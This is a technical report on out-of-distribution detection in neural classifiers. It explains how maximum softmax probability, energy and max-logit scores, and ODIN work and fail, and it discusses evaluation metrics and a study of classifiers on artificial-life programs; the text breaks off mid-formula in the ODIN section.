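# Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neural Classifiers and How to Evaluate It

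## What it means for an input to be out of distribution

A neural classifier trained only to distinguish cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, because those are its only possible outputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to recognise such inputs so that the surrounding system can withhold the prediction or pass the input to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

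### From an image to a forced label

The airplane is an example from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and it is worth following through the network. Most of the layers serve to turn the pixels into a vector of activations, the features. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. Suppose that the airplane produces a logit of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum,

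$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ for the input $x$. Dog gets $e^4/(e^1+e^4)$, about 0.95, and cat gets the remaining 0.05. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, so the airplane comes out as a dog, with 95% confidence.

A classifier trained on cats and dogs can label an airplane a dog even when every step works as intended. It learned features that distinguish cats from dogs, and an airplane may happen to share some of the features that count towards dog. Its two output probabilities also sum to one by construction, so it cannot assign any probability to "neither".

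A detector computes a detection score, a single number for each input, and compares it with a threshold. The system accepts the input and keeps the classifier's label if the score is above the threshold, and rejects the input if it is below. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest class probability, which is 0.95 in the example. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would accept the airplane and label it a dog, and softmax confidence is generally an unreliable signal of an unseen class. MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on a trained classifier without retraining it.

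### The basic terms

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The distribution can change in two main ways. Semantic shift introduces classes for which the classifier has no label, such as airplanes for a classifier trained only on animals. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when a photograph of a cat is blurred. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) describes covariate shift as a change between training and test in $p(x)$, the distribution of images, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, stays the same.

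Unseen classes also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. Near-OOD inputs are similar to the training classes (a fox, for the cat-and-dog classifier), and far-OOD inputs plainly are not (the airplane, or a page of text). Benchmarks apply these terms differently. *OpenOOD* (2022) uses near-OOD for datasets with only semantic shift, while its far-OOD datasets may also have an obvious covariate shift. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), groups outlier datasets by image content when the training set is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Content gave no clear dividing line for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so the benchmark groups the outlier datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Low near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore partly a result of the grouping.

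This report treats in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class, so a false positive is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input that the system accepts. A high score means ID. Two metrics summarise how well a score separates the two groups. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. For example, with 1,000 pets as ID inputs and 1,000 airplanes as OOD inputs, an FPR@95 of 30% means that the threshold accepts 950 pets and 300 airplanes.

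AUROC and FPR@95 can give rather different impressions of the same detector, and each leaves out some information. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested MSP on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using cropped images from Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection, as the outliers. The AUROC was 95.3%, and the FPR@95 was 34.7%.

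Zhang and colleagues use a different convention, making OOD the positive class and using high scores to indicate it. This doesn't change AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because flipping both the labels and the sign of the score leaves the ordering of each pair intact. But it does change FPR@95, which becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Anyone comparing FPR@95 across papers has to check which version each paper reports.

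Several neighbouring problems share some of this vocabulary:

- Outlier detection in statistics looks for points that lie far from the rest of a given dataset, and such a point can be a rare draw from the very same distribution, like an odd-looking cat.
- Open-set recognition asks a classifier to reject unseen classes and label the known ones accurately, and Yang and colleagues find that it differs from OOD detection mostly by custom, since its benchmarks usually split the classes of one dataset where OOD benchmarks bring in other datasets.
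- Calibration concerns whether the classifier is right about 80% of the time on ID inputs to which it gives 80% confidence.
- Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, to produce a wrong label.

### Which differences count

"Comes from a different distribution" is an incomplete definition of out of distribution, because a distribution is a property of a whole population of inputs and a detector has to judge one input at a time. Liang and colleagues use this definition when they state the task: images are drawn from a mixture of two distributions, and the detector has to tell which of the two each image came from. But two distributions can be clearly different even when no single draw from the second looks unusual under the first. Suppose the training distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second normal distribution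 has the same mean and standard deviation 0.1. Draws from the second fall close to 0, where the training distribution is densest, so their average log density under the training distribution (about −0.92) is higher than that of the training distribution's own draws (about −1.42).

Zhang and colleagues, who found no formal definition in earlier work, exclude such cases by requiring the two distributions to have almost no overlap. Some region must hold nearly all the probability of the OOD distribution and almost none of the ID distribution. Both are joint distributions over inputs and labels. For example, a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the animal distribution gives no density to a car labeled "car".

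This helps with the airplane but not with the blurred cat. If none of the training photographs is blurred, then blurred cats also lie in a region with almost no ID probability, and the definition, taken literally, makes them OOD. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count a blurry dog as in-distribution because its label is among the known ones. That may well be the right choice for an image classifier, but it depends on a judgment about which differences matter, and that judgment does not follow from the mathematical definition.

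Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that only context can determine whether an input counts as out of distribution. Images vary in many ways, most of them irrelevant to any given task, and which of them should raise an alarm depends on the task. Their example is a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still identify the bed despite the odd surroundings. Wanting the object recogniser to become less certain there is in effect asking for a biased model that relies on beds being in bedrooms. A system should therefore detect shifts in the factors relevant to its task and be robust to shifts in the others, such as camera artefacts and image compression.

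If that is right, many standard tests measure the wrong thing. They usually train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and treat another, such as photographs of house numbers or scenes, as OOD. Ahmed and Courville object that low-level image statistics are enough to tell such datasets apart, and that even two datasets of everyday objects have quirks that come from how people collected them. A detector can then do well by recognizing which dataset an image came from, regardless of what the image shows. They add that trivial baselines perform reasonably well on these tests.

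Their remedy is to hold out classes from a single dataset. They train a classifier on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, test whether the detector flags the tenth, and repeat this for each class. For harder and more realistic cases, they use small subsets of ImageNet, including six kinds of spider and twelve kinds of hound. A tool that identifies species from naturalists' photographs, for example, has to detect a new kind of spider among known ones. The known and unknown classes now share a source, which removes most of the shortcut. But because the test contains so little covariate shift, it doesn't show whether the detector would also reject a blurred photograph of a hound.

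The paper that gave the field its name also tested inputs that did not belong to new classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a sentiment classifier on amateur film reviews and used product reviews and snippets from professional film critics as the OOD examples. MSP reached an AUROC of 95% on the product reviews and 94% on the snippets. But the classifier's labels, favourable and unfavourable, also apply to the critics' snippets, so the detector gets credit for rejecting text that the classifier might have labelled correctly. Whether it should reject such text depends on what the classifier is for.

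In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) argue that the term covers several problems. They criticise "difference in distribution" as a definition and propose four types of OOD data instead: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. A blurred cat would seem to belong to the transformed type and an airplane to the complement type. They worry that researchers will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only for one type. They ask researchers to state the scope of the shift they studied and offer a template for doing so.

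Researchers have still not agreed on a definition. Yang and colleagues describe detecting semantic shift as the mainstream concern and detecting covariate shift as controversial, because the latter conflicts with the effort to make classifiers generalise. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) records both usages, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each type of image corruption as a separate OOD family. Other work adds a second boundary besides the training distribution. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) introduces an "intended distribution" that is wider than the training one. For example, the training photographs may show birds only on trees, while the classifier is meant for birds on water and snow as well. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) similarly distinguishes "in-task"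 data from in-distribution data.

### When to reject the blurred cat

An application that sorts holiday pictures should put a blurred photo of a cat in the cat folder, so a detector would be wrong to reject it as out of distribution.

Other systems should reject blurred images. Yang and colleagues name medical image classification as a case where a model should be very conservative and make predictions only for inputs that match its training distribution. A blurred scan may still show a tumour, and its correct label has not changed, but nobody has evidence that the classifier can label it correctly. In a vehicle, blur can also be a sign of a faulty camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists a camera that produces blurred images among the hardware faults that cause covariate shift. An alarm is useful in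 that case even if the classifier labels the image correctly, because the camera may need attention.

Hodge and colleagues also distinguish two boundaries that people tend to conflate when they use the word "distribution". One is the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the vehicle and argued that it is safe. The other is what the model has learned. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but may appear in so few training images that the model never learned it. Flagging either sign is correct with respect to the model, but the car has to handle the rare European sign, so flagging that one also exposes a gap in the training data.

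A third answer leaves distributions aside. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) proposes to reject the inputs that the model gets wrong, wherever they come from, and reports experiments in which very good OOD results gave a false impression of safety. The comparison of detectors on OOD data also failed to identify the one that was best at catching errors. The possible rules agree about the airplane, since any label it gets is wrong, and part ways on nearly everything else:

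| Input and label | Reject unseen classes | Reject any departure from the training data | Reject the model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane, labelled dog | reject | reject | reject |
| Blurred cat, labelled cat | accept | reject | accept |
| Blurred cat, labelled dog | accept | reject | reject |
| Sharp, typical cat, labelled dog | accept | accept | reject |

The rule for what counts as OOD affects a detector's measured quality even when its scores stay the same. If blurred cat images are among the OOD test inputs, low scores on them count in the detector's favour, but if they are among the ID inputs, the same scores count against it. Zhang and colleagues added covariate-shifted images to the ID test set, a setup they call full-spectrum detection, and found it a significant challenge for all current methods.

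An evaluation therefore starts with deciding which inputs the system should reject, including whether it should reject blurred cats. The next step is to choose a detection score. Many scores have parameters to tune, and all need a threshold. The OOD examples used to set these are the validation outliers. The test outliers are a separate set, used only to measure the finished detector. They should be different kinds of input from the validation outliers, because a deployed system will meet inputs that nobody collected in advance. The third step is to measure the detector's performance, using AUROC, FPR@95 or the number of errors at the threshold the system will use in deployment. The last step is to find out why the detector fails. If it accepts airplanes, the network may have given them the same features as dogs, or the features may have differed and the score discarded the difference.

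## Why softmax confidence does not reliably flag unseen classes

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) works fairly well as a detection score in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 after finding that the largest class probability tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones, and researchers still use it as the baseline for newer scores. But the tendency has exceptions, such as the airplane classified as a dog with 95% confidence. These exceptions follow from what softmax computes and from what a classifier has to learn in training.

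### How well MSP works

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on images, text and speech, and then gave each one inputs from another source or from subjects they had left out of training. These are some of their results:

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on the OOD inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
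| MNIST handwritten digits | handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | typeface characters (notMNIST) | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 other newsgroup subjects | 75% | 65% |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other Reuters subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Wall Street Journal text | tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Wall Street Journal text | weblogs | 61% | 93% |
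| English speech (TIMIT) | the same speech with street noise | 100% | 52% |
| English speech (TIMIT) | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

The networks date from 2016, and Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compute MSP on their own classifiers instead of comparing against these exact values.

The last two columns are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, where an even split over the ten digits would give 10%, but most real digits scored even higher, so the AUROC was still 90%. MSP can therefore be a decent detection score even when it makes no sense as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high values to the exponential in softmax. Raising one logit by 3 multiplies its weight by about 20, so outputs close to an even split are rare, whatever the input.

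MSP did worst on the weblogs, in a test where the classifier labels each word with its part of speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that weblogs are closer in style to newspaper text than tweets are. The newsgroup test was also hard. Its unseen subjects came from the same collection as the known ones, which leaves fewer incidental differences for a detector to pick up. But the Reuters test has the same design, and MSP reached 95% on it.

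### Why it beats chance

Ordinary training includes no OOD inputs, so it is not obvious why MSP should be lower on them at all. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) seek to explain this in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They report that softmax confidence reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks, and that modifications designed to capture a network's lack of knowledge typically add only 1% to 5%.

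Their explanation starts at the last layer. Let $h$ be the feature vector of an input and $w_k$ the weights of class $k$. Leaving out a small constant, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the class's weights. Training tends to spread the weight vectors of the classes evenly and to make them about equally long. It also gathers the features of each class into a cluster that lies far from the origin, in nearly the same direction as the weights of that class.

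The earlier layers respond most strongly to the patterns that helped to separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns, which makes its feature vector shorter. It may also combine some of them in an unusual way, in which case the vector points somewhere between the class directions. Either change usually lowers MSP. Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1 that lie 120° apart in a plane. A feature vector of length 8 that points straight at one class gives an MSP of 0.99999. At length 2 the MSP is 0.91, and turning the shorter vector 45° towards a second class lowers it to 0.69.

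High accuracy does not ensure that a network has this structure. Pearce and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on three of the ten MNIST digits and used pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. In some runs they fixed the last layer's weights in advance, in various arrangements, and trained only the other layers. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but MSP reached a high AUROC only in networks whose last-layer weights were either evenly spread or learned during training.

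### Softmax compares the known classes with each other

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the largest exponential gives

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}},$$

so MSP depends only on the gaps between the logits. Logits of 6 and 1 give $1/(1+e^{-5})$, about 0.993. Logits of 16 and 11 give exactly the same value, and so do −4 and −9. If the classes are cat and dog, the three inputs may differ enormously in how much evidence the network found for either animal, from a great deal to less than none. MSP is nonetheless 0.993 for all of them, because the evidence for cat exceeds the evidence for dog by the same amount each time.

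The overall level of the logits, which softmax removes, is often informative because a short feature vector tends to produce small logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) illustrates this with two images and a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset has an MSP of 0.99, but their largest logits are about 11.2 and 7.1. Liu et al. chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to try scores that keep the level, such as the largest logit or the paper's energy score.

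### A correct posterior can be confident where there is no data

One might hope that a better classifier would solve the problem, for instance one whose probabilities are exactly right. It would not, because the probability of a class given an input does not depend on how common that input is. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}.$$

If every class density $p(x \mid k)$ becomes a billion times smaller, the factor cancels and the posterior stays the same.

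If two equally common classes are normally distributed on a line, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the exact posterior of the second class is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. At $x = 10$ this is $1/(1+e^{-20})$, about two parts in a billion below 1, even though the input is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean and both class densities there are almost zero.

| Input $x$ | Density of the training distribution | MSP of the exact posterior |
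| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.0000000000000000005 | 0.999999998 |

In this example MSP ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order, because the density falls steadily with distance from 0 while MSP rises. If the OOD inputs all lie near 10, practically every ID input has a lower MSP than they do, and the AUROC is close to 0, far worse than guessing.

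The posterior is correct under the assumption that one of the two classes produced the input. Given that assumption, an input of 10 almost certainly came from the second class. More training data would only bring a classifier closer to this posterior. A detector has to determine whether the assumption holds, and the posterior contains no information about that.

### Confidence far from the training data

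In the example with two classes on a line, the gap between the logits is $2x$, so it grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a similar result for networks built with ReLUs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The theorem covers networks that combine ReLUs with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and with average or max pooling, including many standard image classifiers.

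A network of this kind is piecewise affine. It divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within region $l$ the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $V^l x + a^l$. Row $k$ of the matrix $V^l$ gives the slope of the logit of class $k$. Hein and colleagues assume that no region has two identical rows. Then for almost any input $x$, some class has a softmax probability that approaches 1 as one multiplies $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$:

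$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k\, p(k \mid \alpha x) = 1.$$

"Almost any" means that the exceptions form a set of volume zero. The proof has three steps:

1. The inputs $\alpha x$ lie on a straight ray from the origin. Every region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it, because the segment between the two visits would have to lie inside the region as well. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of $\alpha$ the ray stays in a single region for good.
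2. In that last region each logit is a straight-line function of $\alpha$, with slope $v_k \cdot x$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of the region's matrix.
3. Since no two rows are identical, one class has a strictly larger slope than all the others, except for a set of inputs with volume zero. Its lead over every other class therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

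For example, let the logits in the last region be $0.3\alpha + 2$ for cat and $0.1\alpha + 5$ for dog. At $\alpha = 10$ they are 5 and 6, and the network gives dog a probability of 0.73. At $\alpha = 100$ they are 32 and 15, and the network gives cat a probability of about $1 - 4 \times 10^{-8}$. Dividing all logits by a constant before softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the $\alpha$ needed to reach the same confidence.

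Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak. It fails, for instance, where the network's output is constant, so the theorem does not apply to points in that region. The result also depends on the architecture. They prove the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from the data, all the logits are therefore nearly equal, and so are the class probabilities.

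The more serious limitation for image classifiers is that the theorem needs inputs that can be scaled up without limit. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a photograph multiplied by 100 is no longer a valid image, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They did test the effect by scaling up images of random noise. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for an MNIST network. When they brought the scaled images back into the range from 0 to 1, the networks for each of the four training sets still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. Valid images with no recognisable content can therefore get very high confidence, and they are easy to make.

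Confidence is less extreme on ordinary outliers. The same CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100, and the AUROC of MSP was about 85% on both outlier sets. But when Hein and colleagues made small changes to noise images to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, mean confidence rose to 100% and the AUROC fell to 3.5%.

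Pearce and colleagues conclude from their diagnostic experiments that MSP's failure on standard image benchmarks is due less to this sort of extrapolation than to overlap, in which OOD images get features that lie among those of the training classes. This fits their account of the filter. Hein's construction makes the logits larger and larger, whereas an unfamiliar photograph usually has a shorter feature vector than a familiar one. The theorem is best read as ruling out a guarantee for ReLU networks on unbounded inputs, and it is much less useful for predicting how MSP will do on a given set of photographs.

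### Uncertainty about the label

A classifier can have a low MSP because the input is ambiguous between known classes, which has little to do with whether the input belongs to any of them. In the standard terms, which Pearce and colleagues use, aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlapping classes, as with a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a digit classifier receives a picture of a shirt. A network can learn to divide its probability between 1 and 7 because the training data contain ambiguous digits. The data contain no shirts, so the training loss does not depend on what the network outputs for one.

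MSP can therefore be too high for an unseen class and too low for known ones. A photograph of a cat and a dog together might produce logits of 16 and 16, for an MSP of 0.5, while the airplane from the earlier example has an MSP of 0.95. Any threshold that rejects the airplane also rejects the cat and dog photograph.

Li and colleagues tested for this on ImageNet, where each image has one official label but many images show objects from several classes. They used human annotations to identify these multi-label images, which are ID by any definition because they come from the same source as the rest of ImageNet. Classifiers were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet images. Scores based on the logits, including MSP, separated the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

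The opposite error is a confident label for something outside every known class. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of them trucks, and its confidence on the dogs had almost the same distribution as on real trucks. The images clearly showed dogs, so mislabelled data did not cause the error. Large networks trained on ImageNet made the same error on the "Striped" class of a texture dataset, where all the logit-based scores that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance. A plausible reason is that the networks use stripes to recognise some ImageNet classes, such as zebras, and so confidently label a striped cloth as one of them. However, "Striped" is a single class that Li and colleagues chose as an example of failure, and the full texture dataset was easier.

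A broader comparison covered 14 pretrained networks and three outlier datasets: ImageNet-OOD, the textures, and iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, MSP accepted 66.5% of the outliers on average, and three other logit-based scores each averaged above 60%. Larger networks with more pretraining accepted fewer outliers. A fairly small network, ResNet-18, accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD and 71% of the textures, while the largest, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56% and 48%.

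Li and colleagues attribute these errors to outliers on which the networks have low uncertainty, but this is probably only part of the explanation. FPR@95 also depends on the threshold, which ambiguous ID images lower. If accepting 95% of ImageNet means accepting everything with an MSP above 0.3, then an outlier with an MSP of 0.4 is also accepted, even though the prediction is not confident. The 66.5% average includes both kinds of error and does not separate them.

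The text experiment used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on test data from Multi-NLI, the collection it was trained on. The OOD inputs were sentence pairs from two other collections. MSP accepted 95.6% of the pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and 82.6% of the pairs from QNLI, which come from questions about Wikipedia articles. At this threshold, a score unrelated to the text's origin would accept 95%, so the detector did no better than chance on SNLI. The paper's running text puts QNLI above 92%, but its table gives between 83% and 88% for all four scores.

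But the SNLI pairs carry the same three labels as the training data, so the shift from mixed genres to captions is a covariate shift, and BART may well have labelled most of the captions correctly. The experiment is good evidence that MSP doesn't detect a change in the source of a text, but it provides no evidence about unseen classes. A user who only wants correct labels might want the system to accept the captions.

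An older result of Hendrycks and Gimpel also suggests that MSP responds to how hard an input is to label. They added background noise, such as street and restaurant sounds, to speech recordings. For one network, the noise more than doubled the transcription errors, and MSP detected the noisy recordings with AUROCs of 98% to 100%. For a second network, of a different design, the same kinds and amount of noise raised the error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the AUROCs were between 68% and 94%. The networks differ in other ways too, which may also have affected the AUROCs.

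This makes MSP a more natural detector of the classifier's own mistakes, the other use Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. On ordinary test images, it separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. Any label the classifier gives to an input from an unseen class is also a mistake, but nothing in training specifically makes it uncertain about that kind of mistake.

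### Certain and wrong about artificial life

Scientists have proposed using machine learning to look for signs of life in samples from other planets, and these samples may well differ from anything in the training data. Gupta and Adami (2026) built a version of this problem in *Can AI Detect Life?* in which they could check every answer. They used Avida, a software system in which short computer programs copy themselves and evolve. Its language has 26 instructions, so there are about 5.4 trillion programs of length nine, and an earlier exhaustive search had found that 36,171 of them can reproduce.

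Gupta and Adami trained a small neural network to distinguish these replicators from an equal number of randomly chosen programs that can't reproduce. On 7,236 test programs it made two errors, both false positives, for an accuracy of 99.97%. They then started from arbitrary programs and changed one instruction at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the network's confidence that the program was a replicator. After 50 queries to the network the average confidence was about 80%, and after 150 it was 100%. None of the 1,560 runs ended at a real replicator, and most ended three or four instructions away from one.

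Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a transformer all failed in the same way, reaching 100% confidence under the same search. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, was somewhat less susceptible, with an average confidence of 41% or 75% depending on how the starting programs were chosen. The search also found real replicators most often with the random forest, in 13% and 26% of runs.

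The result depends heavily on the search. When Gupta and Adami accepted every change regardless of its effect, the highest confidence in 300 queries averaged only 19% to 29%. Universe Today quotes Adami as saying that there are so many deceptive sequences that the likelihood of encountering one is "substantial". The random walks give little support to that claim if it means that a typical sample would fool the network.

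The rarity of replicators is a better reason for concern. The network made two false positives among 3,618 non-replicators, or about 1 in 1,800. At that rate, it would accept some 3 billion non-replicators across all 5.4 trillion programs, which include only 36,171 real replicators. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but false positives would still outnumber real replicators even if the true rate were much lower. A test set that is half replicators cannot reveal this problem, because replicators are about 75 million times as common in it as among all programs.

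It is also debatable whether the deceptive programs are OOD. They are non-replicators, a class the network was trained on, and the training examples of that class came from the whole space of programs. But the training set contained only about 29,000 non-replicators, roughly one in 190 million of those that exist, so it included hardly any that almost replicate. Gupta and Adami showed that a classifier can label its test set almost perfectly and still give wrong answers with very high confidence on other inputs. They did not test an unseen class or the chemical measurements that a space mission would collect, and they say their study can only suggest a weakness in classifiers of such data.

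### What one can expect from MSP

MSP often beats chance on natural images, and Pearce and colleagues give a credible reason why it should. But this does not guarantee an AUROC above 0.5 on every set of outliers. A classifier with exactly correct posteriors can have an AUROC close to 0, as in the example with two classes on a line, and Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.035 on images constructed to defeat detection.

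A result for maximum softmax probability (MSP) holds only for the network and set of outliers tested. Liu and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network on several outlier datasets, including two collections of scene photographs, LSUN and Places365. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP accepted 31% of the cropped LSUN images and 59% of the Places365 images.

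## Other detection scores and what each one measures

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends only on the gaps between the logits. Most other detection scores use the overall level of the logits, the feature vector from which the classifier computes them, or both. A few methods train several networks or a separate model of the training data.

### The largest logit and the energy score

The simplest alternative to MSP is to leave out the softmax step and use the largest logit itself:

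$$s_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k z_k.$$

The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses all the logits:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The sum is the denominator of softmax, so the two scores and MSP are closely related: $s_{\text{energy}} = s_{\text{max}} - \log \text{MSP}$. The last term adds between 0 and the logarithm of the number of classes. For a cat-and-dog classifier, the scores come out as follows:

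| Input | Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak evidence for a cat | 6, 1 | 0.993 | 6 | 6.007 |
| Strong evidence for a cat | 16, 11 | 0.993 | 16 | 16.007 |
| A cat and a dog together | 16, 16 | 0.500 | 16 | 16.693 |
| Airplane | 1, 4 | 0.953 | 4 | 4.049 |

MSP cannot separate the first two inputs, while the largest logit and the energy score each differ by 10 between them. MSP is also higher for the airplane than for the photograph of both animals. The other two scores reverse that order because the photograph produced large logits and the airplane produced small ones. These logits are invented, however, and an airplane that produced logits of 1 and 20 would be accepted as in-distribution under all three scores.

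Ambiguity lowers MSP more when there are many similar classes. If ten dog breeds each get a logit of 16 and everything else is far below, MSP is 0.1, although the image plainly shows a dog. For this reason, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) proposed using the largest logit as the score instead. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart, this raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With ImageNet as the training set, the AUROC rose from 80% to 87% on textures and from 79% to 83% on scenes, but fell from 89% to 79% on one kind of random noise.

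They also trained a network on the 365 scene classes of Places365, where using the largest logit raised the average AUROC from 76% to 86%. Most of this gain came from computer-generated blobs (72% to 98%) and textures (65% to 79%). The largest logit evidently helped least in the near-OOD case. On photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the only outliers that resemble the training classes, AUROC rose from 61% to 64%.

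Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network with six outlier datasets. The average FPR@95 fell from 51% to 33%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the house-number and texture datasets, AUROC fell even though FPR@95 improved. On those two datasets, the energy score therefore did better at the threshold used for FPR@95 but worse overall across the range of thresholds.

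Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, since training tends to raise it on the training data. The training loss doesn't guarantee this. Adding the same number to all the logits of an input leaves its class probabilities, and therefore its loss, unchanged, but shifts the energy score by that number. Two classifiers with identical probabilities on every input can therefore rank the same inputs differently by energy. Whether the level of the logits is informative depends on the features the network learned. For example, Pearce and colleagues describe networks in which unfamiliar images have shorter feature vectors.

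Both scores need one forward pass through the network and no training data. The energy score has an optional temperature, which divides the logits before the sum, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made detection worse. With the temperature left at 1, only the threshold has to be set.

### ODIN

ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax probability but changes both the softmax function and the image. The changed softmax has a temperature $T$:

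$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The detector then works in four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and find the class $\hat y$ with the largest probability.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log S_{\hat y}(x;T)$ with respect to the pixels, which requires a backward pass.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability: $\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T))$.
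4. Run the changed image through the network and use its largest probability at temperature $T$ as the score.

The temperature is often 1,000, which makes all the class probabilities nearly equal. The tiny differences that remain still give an order. For $K$ classes with average logit $\bar z$, the largest probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right),$$

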